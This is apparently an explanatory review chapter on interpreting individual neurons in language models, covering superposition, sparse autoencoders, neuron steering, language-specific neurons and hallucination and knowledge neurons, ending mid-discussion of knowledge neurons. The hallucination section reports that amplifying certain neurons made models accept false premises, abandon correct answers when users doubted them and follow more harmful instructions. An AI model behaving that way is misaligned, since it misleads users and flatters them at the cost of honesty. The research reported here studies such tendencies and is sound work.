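Nikankin and colleagues (2025) described arithmetic in language models as a "bag of heuristics", according to *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, a July 2026 preprint by Naganna, Sijan and Kalita. In this account, the model does arithmetic with many neurons that each apply a simple rule, rather than with a general procedure. Some neurons respond to a range of numbers or a pattern of digits, and others to a remainder or two equal inputs. Nikankin and colleagues mostly used problems written in plain symbols, such as "36 + 47 =". Naganna and colleagues tested whether the same neurons also work on word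 problems and Python code.

They used three Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion weights. For each format and each of the four basic operations, they ranked neurons by how much replacing their activations changed the probability of the right answer. They then took the neurons that ranked highly in all three formats. The lists for different formats overlapped most when they kept the top 50 to 100 neurons per layer, and became more specific to each format when they kept more.

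In the 8B model, researchers held all neurons in the upper half of the network at their averages, except for a set of shared neurons. For addition and subtraction, around 100 to 500 shared neurons per layer, at most 3.5% of the layer, preserved nearly all of the signal for the right answer. Multiplication and division required more neurons. Disabling only the shared neurons quickly destroyed the signal, while disabling the same number of random neurons had little effect. Attention and the lower half of the model stayed intact, so the results concern the last stage of the calculation.

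The models often solve a problem in one format and fail in another. The 8B model got 97% of multiplications right in code, 75% in symbols and 65% in word problems. Naganna and colleagues took problems that the model had solved as code or words but not as symbols, and copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one. This corrected more than 97% of the errors in addition and subtraction and 80% to 85% of those in multiplication. Copying the activations of random neurons corrected almost none. They conclude that the failures come from wrong activations in a shared circuit rather than from different circuits.

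The experiment shows that the shared neurons affect the answer in the same way in each format, but it doesn't show that they calculate the answer. A simple classifier could read the answer from the 8B model's stream at around layer 19, and the copied neurons came from layer 16 upward. So the neurons copied from the successful run may have contained the finished answer as well as any steps toward it.

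Although the shared neurons are called "form-invariant", their rules also varied between formats. A neuron can follow several types of rule, and on average only 30.6% of the shared neurons had exactly the same set of types in symbols, words and code. The figure was 53.9% for addition and 20.1% for multiplication. Most of the others kept some of their rules. For any two formats, the rule types present in both averaged 75% of those present in either.

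## Neurons that respond to several unrelated things

*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, Korean text and HTTP requests (the messages web browsers send to servers). A neuron that responds to several unrelated features, or properties of the text, is called polysemantic, while one that responds to only a single feature is called monosemantic.

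In their 2023 study of the Pythia models, Gurnee and colleagues found a similar neuron in the second layer of the smallest model. It fires on "factors" in "prime factors" and also on the fragment "International Coven". In a search of 10 billion tokens, 16 of its top 20 examples were the "he" in German words that begin with "Schönhe". Someone who read only those 20 examples would think it detects one German word fragment.

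Whether two things are unrelated is partly a judgment. A neuron that responds to cats and dogs might be detecting pets. But one neuron in Inception v1, an image-recognition network, responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars, and no ordinary concept covers both. Researchers first noticed the problem in image models. According to *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity*, Szegedy and colleagues observed in 2013 that single neurons in such models seemed no easier to interpret than random combinations of neurons.

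### The argument against neurons as units

Polysemantic neurons have led many interpretability researchers to conclude that neurons are the wrong unit for explaining a language model. The argument has four steps:

1. Text has more features that help with prediction than a model has neurons.
2. Most features are rare, so several of them can share a neuron at little cost.
3. Trained models therefore share neurons between features, and many neurons respond to unrelated things.
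4. We can't explain what such a neuron is doing by looking at that neuron alone.

Phrases show how features can outnumber neurons. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 2.5 billion two-token sequences. Even if only one in 10,000 of these is common enough to matter, that leaves 250,000 phrases, and the smallest Pythia model has about 12,000 neurons. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) describes the general situation with a chain of inequalities, where ≪ means "far fewer than":

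active features ≪ neurons ≪ features ≪ possible combinations of active features

If a layer responds to more features than it has neurons, its neurons must respond to more than one feature on average. But a model could avoid this by responding only to the most useful features, with one neuron for each. Which option gives better predictions depends on how much harm sharing neurons does.

### How features can share neurons

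Storing more features than there are neurons or dimensions is called superposition. In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage and colleagues studied it in tiny networks with artificial data, where they knew all the features in advance. One network has to squeeze five features into two numbers and then recover them:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Here x lists the five feature values and h holds the two numbers. Each column of W is the direction that represents one feature. Wᵀ is W with its rows and columns swapped, so the network uses the same direction to write and read each feature. Training reduces the squared difference between x and x′, giving more weight to errors in the more important features.

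When the features are usually present, the network gives the two most important ones a dimension each and drops the other three. When they are usually absent, it stores more than two by giving them overlapping directions, and it can still recover a feature that appears alone. For example, suppose the five directions are evenly spaced around a circle, 72 degrees apart, and only the first feature is present, with a value of 1. Before the bias and ReLU are applied, the network's values are 1 for that feature, 0.31 for its two neighbors and −0.81 for the other two. A bias of −0.31 cancels the neighbors' values, and the ReLU sets the negative values to zero, which leaves only the first feature, at 0.69.

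Features can share neurons in the same way. In this invented example, six features share four neurons, and each feature activates two of them.

| Feature | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korean text | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Citation | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Dialogue | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| HTTP request | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| DNA sequence | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Recipe | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

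Korean text and citations both activate neuron 1, so its activation alone isn't enough to tell them apart. Neuron 2 is active for Korean text but not for citations. A neuron in a later layer could therefore detect Korean text by computing ReLU(a₁ + a₂ − 1), which is 1 for Korean text and 0 for each of the other five features.

The scheme fails when two features occur together. A citation in Korean gives activations of 2, 1, 1 and 0, so similar later neurons for dialogue and HTTP requests would also fire. Researchers call such errors interference. If each feature independently appears on 1% of tokens, two or more occur together on about 0.15% of tokens. If each appears on half of tokens, that rises to 89%. Sharing neurons therefore causes little interference only when features are rare.

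Gurnee and colleagues point out that phrases are especially easy to combine because only one two-token sequence can end at any given token. A layer can therefore store many phrases in the same neurons without two ever being present at once. However, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that frequent features may need cleaner directions of their own.

Polysemantic neurons can also arise for reasons other than superposition. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, reports that a network's random starting weights and the penalties used in training can produce them even when the network has enough dimensions to give each feature its own. A polysemantic neuron therefore doesn't prove that the model has too few dimensions for its features.

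### "Social security" in three neurons

The early Pythia neurons that fired on "social security" are evidence that language models use superposition. They also fired on unrelated phrases, some of which activated them even more strongly. Gurnee and colleagues added the activations of three of these neurons from the same layer. The sum was higher for "social security" than for nearly every other combination of tokens they observed.

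This works because the three neurons have little in common apart from responding to "social security". If the phrase gives each of them an activation of 3, the sum is 9. An unrelated phrase that gives one neuron an activation of 5 and the others nothing has a sum of 5. The researchers give similar examples from early layers of Pythia 1B for all 21 phrases they tested.

Gurnee and colleagues also looked for traces of superposition in the weights. In an idealized model of phrase detection, they found that shared neurons need large input weights and strongly negative biases, which keep a neuron inactive when a phrase matches only partly. The early layers of the Pythia models show this combination much more strongly than the later layers, so they suggest that superposition is most common in the first quarter of the network.

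Several neurons can also outperform one without superposition. A model might recognize athletes with one neuron for soccer players, another for baseball players and so on. Researchers can check for this, because only one neuron would fire for each name. A model might also recognize a living female soccer player with three monosemantic neurons, one for each property. The "social security" neurons fit superposition better, because each responds to the whole phrase and to unrelated phrases. The experiment shows that the sum identifies the phrase, but it doesn't show whether later layers use that sum.

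The main counterexamples are the context neurons that Gurnee and colleagues found in the middle layers, such as the one for French. These neurons seem to be monosemantic. The researchers had expected this because the language of a passage matters for almost every prediction, so interference would make many predictions worse. Contexts can also overlap or be present to a degree, which makes them harder to combine in one neuron than phrases. A French neuron might still respond to something else that is too rare for a random sample to reveal.

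### Whether the same neurons appear in every training run

If neurons were the natural units of a language model, we might expect two copies trained on the same data to end up with many of the same neurons. In 2024, Gurnee and colleagues tested this on copies of GPT-2 that other researchers had trained from different random starting weights. They called a neuron universal if its correlation with its best match in the other copies was, on average, more than 0.5 higher than its correlation with its best match among random blends of neurons. They ran the same test on three models.

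| Model | Neurons | Universal |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 98,304 | 1.23% |
| GPT-2 small | 36,864 | 4.16% |
| Pythia 160M | 36,864 | 1.26% |

The reported count for GPT-2 medium, 1,253 neurons, is actually 1.27%, but the difference doesn't matter here. More surprisingly, GPT-2 small has more universal neurons than GPT-2 medium, about 1,530, or 4.16% of its neurons. Model size alone can't explain this, because Pythia 160M has as many neurons as GPT-2 small but less than a third as many universal ones.

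The universal neurons look more like detectors than the other neurons do. Their input is usually well below the level at which they fire, with occasional large peaks, as we'd expect if each responded to one rare feature. The other neurons' inputs mostly follow a bell curve, the shape you get from adding up many small unrelated influences.

A low match rate may mean that the two copies learned different features, or that they learned the same features but distributed them differently over their neurons. Correlating individual neurons can't show which explanation is right. To find out, researchers need a way to recover features that are spread across neurons.

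### Sparse autoencoders

Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic tried to recover such features with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a separate network trained on the activations of a finished model. Its input x is the list of neuron activations at one position. It converts this list into a longer list of feature activations fᵢ, most of them zero, and then rebuilds x from them:

fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ · (x − b) + cᵢ)

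x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ

Each dᵢ is a vector of length 1 whose entries show how much each neuron takes part in feature i. The vectors eᵢ and the constants b and cᵢ are also learned. Training minimizes the squared error of the rebuilt activations plus a penalty proportional to the sum of the fᵢ.

The penalty makes the SAE learn features instead of copying neurons. In the table of six features, Korean text gives activations of 1, 1, 0 and 0. An SAE could rebuild these from one unit for neuron 1 and another for neuron 2, each with an activation of 1, so the sum is 2. It could also use a single unit for Korean text, with direction (0.71, 0.71, 0, 0) and an activation of 1.41. Both rebuild the activations equally well, but the second has a lower penalty.

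The researchers chose a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons, the simplest kind that has neurons, and trained SAEs on 8 billion sets of activations. They mostly studied an SAE with 4,096 units, eight times the number of neurons.

One SAE unit responds to Arabic script. Arabic tokens are 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the unit is active. Its precision rises with its activation, from 25% when it is barely active to 98% when it is strongly active. It misses some Arabic text, including several cases of the prefix "al-", where another Arabic unit fires instead. Subtracting the unit's contribution made the model worse at predicting Arabic tokens.

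Nobody would have found this feature by examining neurons. Its direction gives substantial weight to 27 neurons, and the three largest weights are negative. The neuron that correlates best with the feature responds to a mixture of non-English languages, with Arabic as a small part. Across the top 20 examples for each of the 512 neurons, only one example contained Arabic.

The researchers chose this feature because it was easy to check, so they also tested typical ones. One of them rated 162 features and neurons without knowing which were which, using text from each unit's whole activation range rather than only the top examples. A score above 8 meant quite interpretable, and a score of 0 meant he couldn't even guess what the unit represented. The median was 12 for features and 0 for neurons. Geva's students, who saw only the strongest examples, had found a pattern in every neuron. Part of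 the difference may come from the different models studied, but it also fits the concern that a polysemantic neuron can look monosemantic when only its strongest activations are examined.

SAEs also help explain the low match rate between training runs. Bricken and colleagues trained a second copy of their model and a separate SAE for it. The median feature had a correlation of 0.72 with its closest match in the other copy, compared with 0.46 for neurons. So the copies learn many of the same features but spread them over their neurons differently.

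### What the autoencoders leave out

An SAE only approximates the neurons' activations. When Bricken and colleagues replaced the activations with the SAE's reconstruction, the model kept 79% of the improvement in prediction that the layer provides. An SAE with 131,072 units kept 94.5%. The rest of the improvement is hard to interpret because it may come from many features that each matter only rarely.

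The number of features also depends on the size of the SAE. An SAE with 512 units had one feature that responded to base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits. An SAE with 4,096 units had three. One preferred letters, another preferred digits, and the third responded to base64 that encodes readable text. Larger SAEs had even more. Bricken and colleagues call this feature splitting. They conjecture that a model has an ideal set of features, which a small SAE summarizes in broader categories.

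Splitting complicates the claim that features outnumber neurons, because we can't count features until we decide how finely to divide them. The claim is probably still true, since even a coarse list of useful phrases would have more entries than a layer has neurons. But features outnumbering neurons is no reason to think that any particular SAE has found the right units.

A related problem is absorption. An SAE might have a unit for words that start with "S" that doesn't fire on "snake" because a narrower snake unit already covers that word. The broader unit then appears to detect all words that start with "S" but misses some unpredictably. For these reasons, Arora and colleagues argue that researchers should see how far they can get with neurons before replacing them.

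### Comparing neurons with autoencoder features

Few researchers had compared SAE features with the neurons of large models on the same tests. Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, compared them in five models, including Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. In one test, a language model described a neuron or feature from texts that activated it, then used the description to predict whether that neuron or feature would be active on new text. The table gives the average scores for a middle layer, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

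| Units | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| SAE features | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| Neurons | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| Neurons, keeping only the ten most active at each token | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| Neurons in an untrained model | 0.68 | 0.66 |

Ye and colleagues conclude that SAEs have only a limited advantage. The last row weakens this conclusion, because neurons with random weights do almost as well as trained ones in Gemma. SAE features score 0.10 above the random baseline there, and ordinary neurons only 0.03 above it. In Llama, the differences are 0.16 and 0.10. Keeping only the ten most active neurons nearly closes the gap between neurons and SAE features, but those ten account for just 16% to 24% of the variation in the layer's output.

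The results on absorption have the same limitation. Neurons scored almost zero, where zero is best, while SAEs scored about 0.09. But the untrained models also scored below 0.01, so a low score doesn't show that a set of units is useful. Reconstruction error is a clearer disadvantage of the SAEs, which captured 70% of the variation in the layer's output in Gemma and 59% in Llama, whereas the neurons produce that output exactly.

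One of the researchers also examined 50 neurons and 50 SAE features, chosen at random, without knowing which were which, and found no clear pattern in 36 of the neurons and 35 of the features. This result is very different from Bricken's. The annotator saw only the ten strongest examples for each unit, which tends to make polysemantic neurons look easier to interpret than they are. The SAEs were also trained on the layer's output instead of on its neurons, and the model was much larger. The comparison is therefore better evidence that many SAE features are hard to interpret than that most neurons are easy to interpret.

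Ye and colleagues then tested whether the two approaches find the same features. They used a transcoder, a relative of the SAE that is trained to imitate a whole MLP layer using units that are rarely active. For 66% of its units, no neuron in the layer had an output vector pointing in a similar direction (a cosine of at least 0.3). The transcoder may have separated features that the neurons mix together, or it may have produced features that the model doesn't use. The researchers can't tell which, and they note that other work has found readable SAE features even in models with random weights.

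Arora and colleagues compared neurons with SAE features by counting how many of each they needed to reproduce a behavior. In the subject-verb agreement task, circuits built from neurons weren't much larger than circuits built from SAE features, though they should be if features are spread over many neurons. With an older method of choosing units, the SAE circuits were somewhat smaller, but with RelP the difference disappeared at about 200 neurons.

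Even a small circuit can be hard to interpret, because each of the 200 neurons could respond to several unrelated things. But the prompt often shows which one a neuron is responding to. When a neuron that responds to both citations and Korean text fires in an English footnote, it has probably detected the citation. Polysemantic neurons are a greater problem for someone who wants a description that holds for all texts than for someone tracing a single prediction.

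### Separating a neuron into readable directions

Avrahamy and colleagues agree that neurons mix features, but think a mixed neuron can still be explained on its own. Their method, ROTATE, splits a neuron's weight vector into several directions, called vocabulary channels, without running the model on any text. It relies on vocabulary kurtosis, which is high when a few tokens score far from the rest.

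Starting from the neuron's weight vector w, ROTATE looks for a nearby vector v with a more concentrated list of tokens. It does this by minimizing:

−λ × log(1 + kurtosis of v's token scores) + 1 − cosine(v, w)

The first term rewards a concentrated list, and the other terms keep v close to w. The constant λ sets the balance between them. After finding one channel, the method sets aside the tokens that stand out most in that channel's list and searches again, so it doesn't find the same channel twice. The researchers repeated this 50 times for each weight vector.

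A channel's description passed the test described earlier if texts that fit the description activated the neuron more than other texts did. For comparison, the researchers ran the same test on features from existing SAEs whose directions were closest to the neuron's weights. The table shows the share of descriptions that passed.

| Model and layer | ROTATE | Better SAE baseline | Random channels |
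|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 18 | 71% | 49% | 25% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 22 | 58% | 46% | 20% |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 4 | 46% | 34% | 17% |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 18 | 47% | 37% | 24% |

SAE scores ranged from 33% to 49% across all layers and both ways of describing SAE features. These SAEs were trained to reconstruct the residual stream, not to break down individual neurons, so the result shows that ROTATE is better specifically at breaking down neurons. More than half of ROTATE's descriptions still failed in Gemma.

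The researchers also tested whether the channels cover most of what activates a neuron. They gave a language model one of the neuron's top examples and five descriptions, one from the matching channel and four from other neurons. The model chose the matching description 49% to 60% of the time, compared with 36% to 49% for SAE features and 20% by chance.

To see whether the channels work separately, Avrahamy and colleagues removed one from the neuron's gate vector:

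new w = w − (w · v)v

The neuron's activation fell almost to zero on texts that matched the removed channel and barely changed on the others. This is partly because each text was matched to the channel that its residual stream pointed along most strongly, so removing that channel was bound to have the largest effect. But this way of matching doesn't guarantee that the activation will fall nearly to zero, or that it will barely change on other texts.

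In a test of the neuron's output, the model turned the output vector into words, with and without one channel. Removing the channel made that channel's tokens 87% to 90% less common, while removing a different channel made them 14% to 24% more common.

ROTATE therefore weakens the claim that we can't explain a polysemantic neuron by itself, at least for features with characteristic tokens. It helps little with a feature such as position in the text, which has no such tokens. Different texts can activate a neuron through different input channels, but whenever its activation is positive, it promotes the tokens of all its output channels at once. If a neuron responds to both Korean text and citations, a citation may also make Korean tokens more likely. Other neurons then have to cancel that effect, so we also need to know about them to explain the prediction.

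### Training models with cleaner neurons

Researchers have also tried to prevent polysemantic neurons by changing how they build and train models. In *Softmax Linear Units* (2022), a team at Anthropic replaced the usual activation function with one that makes the neurons in a layer compete:

SoLU(x) = x × softmax(x)

Suppose four neurons have inputs of 4, 0, 0 and 0. The softmax gives the first neuron a share of about 0.95, so its activation is about 3.8. If the four inputs are all 1, each neuron has a share of 0.25 and an activation of 0.25. A feature concentrated in one neuron passes through almost unchanged, while a feature spread evenly over four loses three-quarters of its strength. During training, this favors putting each feature in its own neuron.

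In tests where raters didn't know which model a neuron came from, the change substantially increased the share of neurons that seemed interpretable. *Anthropic's SoLU (Softmax Linear Unit)* explains that the change alone also made the model's predictions worse. The team recovered nearly all of the lost performance by adding a normalization step after the function, but normalization can amplify weak activations again, including those of features spread over many neurons.

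The team suspected that making neurons cleaner had also hidden some features. *Interpretability Isn't Free* quotes their warning that many features essential to the model's performance probably still don't line up with neurons. If so, the readable neurons could mislead us about how much of the model we understand.

Bricken and colleagues later concluded that this general approach can't produce fully monosemantic language models. They trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time, which rules out superposition because no feature can be a combination of several neurons. Many neurons in these models were still polysemantic.

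They explain why with an example. Suppose a text always contains one of four equally common features, A, B, C or D, and each is always followed by its own token. The model has a single neuron that is either on or off. If the neuron fires only for A, the model predicts perfectly after A but has to guess among three tokens the rest of the time. Its average error is:

¼ × 0 + ¾ × ln 3 ≈ 0.82

If the neuron fires for both A and B, the model always has to guess between two tokens, and its average error is:

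ln 2 ≈ 0.69

The polysemantic neuron gives better predictions, even though the monosemantic one is easier to understand. Training a model to predict text therefore favors a neuron that helps narrow down the next token in several cases over one that determines it in only one. SAEs avoid this problem because they are trained to reconstruct activations rather than predict tokens.

Weight-sparse transformers restrict the connections between neurons instead of the activations. Gao and colleagues (2025) trained models with most of their weights fixed at zero. Each neuron then has only a few input and output connections, which makes the circuits it belongs to easier to trace. This also reduces performance, since a model of a given size becomes less capable as more of its weights are set to zero.

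## Changing single neurons, and why researchers study them

If many neurons respond to several unrelated things, it may seem odd to study them one at a time. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, describe why researchers want to look inside a model at all. We know its architecture, training data and training objective, but these don't let us predict everything the finished model can do. For anyone looking inside, neurons have four attractions:

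- They are exact parts of the model, so an account in terms of neurons leaves nothing out, whereas a sparse autoencoder (SAE) only approximates a layer.
- Reading them takes no extra training, unlike reading SAE features.
- Researchers can switch them on or off by setting an activation to a chosen value and running the rest of the model.
- They may reveal something the model uses but doesn't write, such as the step "Texas" in the question about Dallas.

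### The sentiment neuron

Much of the hope that a single unit could stand for a single idea came from a result in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* (Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever, 2017). They trained a language model on 82 million Amazon product reviews. The model was a recurrent network, an older design than the transformer. A recurrent network reads text in order and keeps one list of numbers, updated as it reads, that summarizes everything so far. Theirs read one byte (roughly one character) at a time, and its list had 4,096 numbers, or units. Each unit carries its value forward through the text, whereas a transformer computes a neuron's activation separately at each position.

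The model learned only to predict the next byte. The researchers then fitted a simple classifier to the units' final values, to judge whether a review was positive or negative, and noticed that one unit tracked sentiment by itself. On film reviews from the website IMDB, its values fell into two clear clusters. A threshold on this unit alone classified 92.30% of the reviews correctly, compared with 92.88% for a classifier that used all 4,096 units. Fixing the unit at 1 made the model write positive reviews, and fixing it at −1 made it write negative ones, though some of the negative reviews still contained a sentence of praise.

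This one unit is enough to judge sentiment, but the other 4,095 units could hold the same information. In that case, adding them would still improve the accuracy only slightly, so the small gap between the two accuracies doesn't establish Radford and colleagues' suggestion that the unit holds almost all the model's information about sentiment.

Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, found that other neurons also hold much of the model's information about sentiment. Removing the sentiment neuron barely affected a classifier's ability to judge sentiment and sometimes may even have helped. A classifier given 100 random units did better than one given the sentiment neuron. Changing this one unit may be enough to change the tone of a review, but researchers who want to know where the model keeps information about tone need to study other units too.

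*Language Models Linearly Represent Sentiment* reports that a single direction mostly captures sentiment across a range of transformer models, with positive text at one end and negative text at the other. A direction can combine the activations of many neurons, so the signal can be simple even if no single neuron carries it.

### Switching neurons on

In their 2022 study, Geva and colleagues used neurons to make GPT-2's output less toxic. They reasoned that if MLP layers work mainly by promoting words, promoting harmless words should make toxic ones less likely. They spent less than five minutes searching the vocabulary projections for output vectors that favor words such as "safe" and "thank", and picked ten. They then fixed the activations of the corresponding neurons at 3, a fairly high value for this model.

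GPT-2 continued 1,225 prompts that tend to lead to extremely toxic text, and an automatic rating service scored the continuations. The table compares the result with those from ten vectors that the rating service helped to choose and from two other methods. One of these methods, self-debiasing, lowers the probability of words that become more likely when an added instruction invites toxic text.

| Method | Toxic continuations | Perplexity |
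|---|---|---|
| Unchanged GPT-2 | 58.5% | 21.7 |
| Ten vectors chosen by hand | 30.8% | 25.3 |
| Ten vectors chosen by automatic rating | 52.7% | 23.8 |
| Self-debiasing | 37.2% | 23.9 |
| List of banned words | 46.9% | not reported |

The hand-picked vectors cut toxic continuations by 47%, more than either rival method, while the automatically chosen ones cut them by only 10%. Forcing ten arbitrary neurons to be active would therefore probably not have worked. The hand-picked vectors also raised perplexity by 17%, which means that GPT-2 became somewhat worse at predicting text.

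Because the activations were fixed, it made no difference what these ten neurons normally respond to. The experiment therefore tested their output vectors, and it is good evidence that the vectors promote the kind of words on their lists. It doesn't show whether GPT-2 ordinarily relies on these neurons to avoid abusive text. To test that, the researchers would have had to switch the neurons off and see whether toxicity rose.

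Davies changed the "dog" neuron in a newer model, Llama 3.1 8B. In the base model, changing the neuron's activation could move the probability of "dog" as the next word from zero to above 90%. Davies then fixed the activation at 145 in the chat version and asked the model for its favorite animal. The unchanged model had named elephants, cats and sloths, and occasionally dogs. The altered model always chose dogs and added matching details, such as a terrier called Rufus. One answer called "houndshounds" the most beautiful breed, so the change may have affected more than the choice of animal.

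This case supports the claim that reading neurons takes little work, since Davies found the neuron from the weights alone and the experiment confirmed that it could control the answer. But changing a neuron can't make the answer more specific than the concept the neuron represents. The closest match for "Dumbledore" was the wizard neuron. When Davies fixed it at a high value, the model named wizards as its favorite characters, but not Dumbledore.

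### Switching off a language

Tang and colleagues (2024) looked for neurons that specialize in one human language. They used language activation probability entropy (LAPE), which compares how often a neuron fires on text in each language. If a neuron fires on 30% of French tokens, 1% of English tokens and 1% of German tokens, these rates rescaled to sum to one are about 0.94, 0.03 and 0.03, and their entropy is 0.28. A neuron that fires equally often in all three languages has an entropy of 1.10. Neurons with low entropy are candidates for being language-specific.

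In *Neuron-Guided Interpretation of Code LLMs*, Yin, Gu and Shen (2026) tried this measure on programming languages and found it unreliable. They scored Llama 3.1 8B by the share of programming problems for which at least one of three attempts passed every test. Setting the supposed Python neurons to zero reduced the Python score by 8% but the JavaScript score by 36%. Setting the supposed JavaScript neurons to zero raised the JavaScript score by 15%. One likely reason is that programming languages share many constructs, such as loops. Another is that a neuron can fire mostly on one language but have little effect on what the model writes.

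Their replacement measure takes the effect into account:

importance for a language = average over its code samples of |activation| × |slope of the error|

The slope is how fast the model's prediction error changes as the activation changes. A neuron counts as specific to a language if its importance for that language is at least 1.5 times its importance for any other, and it ranks in the top 1% overall. The table shows Llama's score in each language before and after removing that language's neurons, and after removing the same number of random ones.

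| Language | Neurons removed | Score before | Specific neurons removed | Random neurons removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C++ | 2,290 | 47.6% | 6.7% | 31.1% |
| Java | 1,008 | 49.4% | 27.4% | 51.2% |
| Python | 4,656 | 46.3% | 7.9% | 37.8% |
| Go | 315 | 34.8% | 4.3% | 32.9% |
| JavaScript | 1,148 | 40.9% | 23.2% | 40.2% |

Go is the clearest example. Removing only 315 neurons nearly destroyed the model's ability to write Go, while its Java score stayed the same and its Python score barely changed. In Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, a larger model built for code, removing the Go neurons cut the Go score from 71.3% to 4.3%.

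Other sets of neurons were less specific. Removing Llama's Python neurons also cut its JavaScript score from 40.9% to 9.2%, but the same experiment in Qwen reduced the JavaScript score by just 1%. The two models must divide programming languages among their neurons differently, so we can infer little from one model's "Python neurons" about what a similar set does in another.

Yin and colleagues also found about 12,000 neurons that matter for all five languages, and removing them reduced every score to zero. But removing 12,000 random neurons lowered the scores by between 54% and 77%, depending on the language, so much of the damage comes from removing so many neurons. Without this comparison, the zero scores could be mistaken for proof of a general programming mechanism.

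These counts aren't comparable with other counts for the same model, because the study also includes units in the attention layers as neurons. That gives about 1.5 million neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, over three times the number of MLP neurons.

### Neurons that go with made-up answers

Language models often state falsehoods with full confidence, which researchers call hallucination. If some neurons behave differently when a model is making something up, their activity would help reveal hallucinations that aren't apparent from the text of the answer. In *H-Neurons*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) searched for such neurons in six open models with 4 to 70 billion weights.

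They asked each model trivia questions ten times over and kept 1,000 questions that it always got right and 1,000 that it always got wrong. For every neuron, they then measured its share of its layer's output at the tokens of the answer itself:

share = length of (aᵢvᵢ) ÷ length of the layer's whole output

A simple classifier learned to tell wrong answers from right ones using these shares. Its training penalized the sum of the absolute weights, which pushes most weights to exactly zero. The neurons left with positive weights, which are more active in wrong answers, are the "H-neurons". They made up less than 0.1% of neurons in every model and about 0.001% in Llama 3.3 70B, or roughly 20 neurons.

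The researchers tested the classifiers on new trivia questions, on biomedical questions and on questions about things that don't exist, such as a medicine called "volor pri octacap". Each cell gives the accuracy with the H-neurons, then with the same number of random neurons.

| Model | Trivia | Biomedical | Nonexistent things |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 76.9% / 62.0% | 71.0% / 56.0% | 71.9% / 56.9% |
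| Llama 3.1 8B | 70.1% / 56.1% | 66.0% / 52.9% | 43.1% / 50.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 82.7% / 68.4% | 74.3% / 66.9% | 96.7% / 69.6% |

So a handful of neurons contains a warning sign that the answer doesn't. But the sign isn't reliable. In Llama 3.1 8B, these neurons did worse than random ones on questions about nonexistent things. Random neurons also did better than guessing in most cases, which suggests that the information is spread across many neurons, as it was for sentiment. Finding the neurons took labeled answers and a trained classifier, although reading them didn't require training a second network.

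Gao and colleagues multiplied the H-neurons' activations by factors from 0 to 3 to see whether these neurons affect behavior. Higher factors generally made the models more likely to accept a false premise, such as cats having feathers, and to rely on misleading text in the prompt. The models also dropped correct answers more often when a user doubted them, and followed more harmful instructions. The researchers conclude that these neurons encode a general tendency to comply, of which making up an answer is one example. Classifiers trained on the chat models also worked on the base models, so the neurons' link with wrong answers existed before the models were trained to chat.

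Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, repeated the search in Gemma 3 4B and a medical version of it, MedGemma 4B. They too could predict wrong answers using two to nine neurons, very well on biomedical questions but poorly on questions people had typed into a search engine. Switching off the chosen neurons changed little. Gemma's accuracy on trivia fell from 49.6% to 47.2%, and MedGemma's on biomedical questions fell from 48.6% to 47.7%. When they switched off random neurons from the same layers instead, accuracy was 48.2% for Gemma and 50.4% for MedGemma.

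Cavus and colleagues count these drops as support for a causal role because they are statistically significant. But the drops are surprising, because if the neurons cause made-up answers, the model should get more questions right without them. The scoring may be partly responsible, since it counted a refusal to answer as wrong. A model that became more cautious would lose some correct guesses and get no credit for refusing. The selection of neurons may matter too. Gao and colleagues changed only neurons with positive weights, while Cavus and colleagues kept every neuron with a nonzero weight, which can include neurons that are more active in correct answers.

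The study's most useful finding is that other neurons could have been chosen instead. Of 22 neurons chosen in Gemma, 19 had a correlation above 0.7 with a neuron that the classifier had not chosen. The penalty on the classifier's weights explains how this can happen. Suppose two neurons always have the same activation and the classifier needs a total weight of 1. The penalty is 1 if all the weight is on one neuron and 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 if it is split equally, so the choice between the two neurons is arbitrary. A penalty on squared weights would be lower for the equal split, at 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. When the researchers switched to squared weights, at most a quarter of the original neurons were still among the top ones.

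Fitting the classifier to resampled versions of the same data also changed which neurons were selected, and no neuron was selected for all three collections of questions. The few neurons on such a list are best seen as samples from a larger group that carries the same signal, rather than as the model's only hallucination neurons.

### The dispute over knowledge neurons

Researchers have been asking the same question about facts for longer, namely whether the neurons that affect an answer are where the model stores it. In *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, Dai, Dong and colleagues (2022) reported that they could trace a fact in BERT to a few MLP neurons. They then edited the fact by changing those neurons' output vectors.

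They located the neurons with a method called integrated gradients. For one neuron with activation a, the score is:

score = a × average slope of p(answer) as the activation rises from 0 to a

Multiplying the average slope by the distance gives the total change. So if the other neurons stay as they are, the score equals the answer's probability with the neuron at its original value minus its probability with the neuron at zero. If BERT gives the right answer a probability of 30%, and would give it 22% with the neuron at zero, the score is 0.08. A high score therefore means that the neuron helps to produce this answer to this prompt, whereas the term "knowledge neuron" also makes a claim about what the neuron stores.

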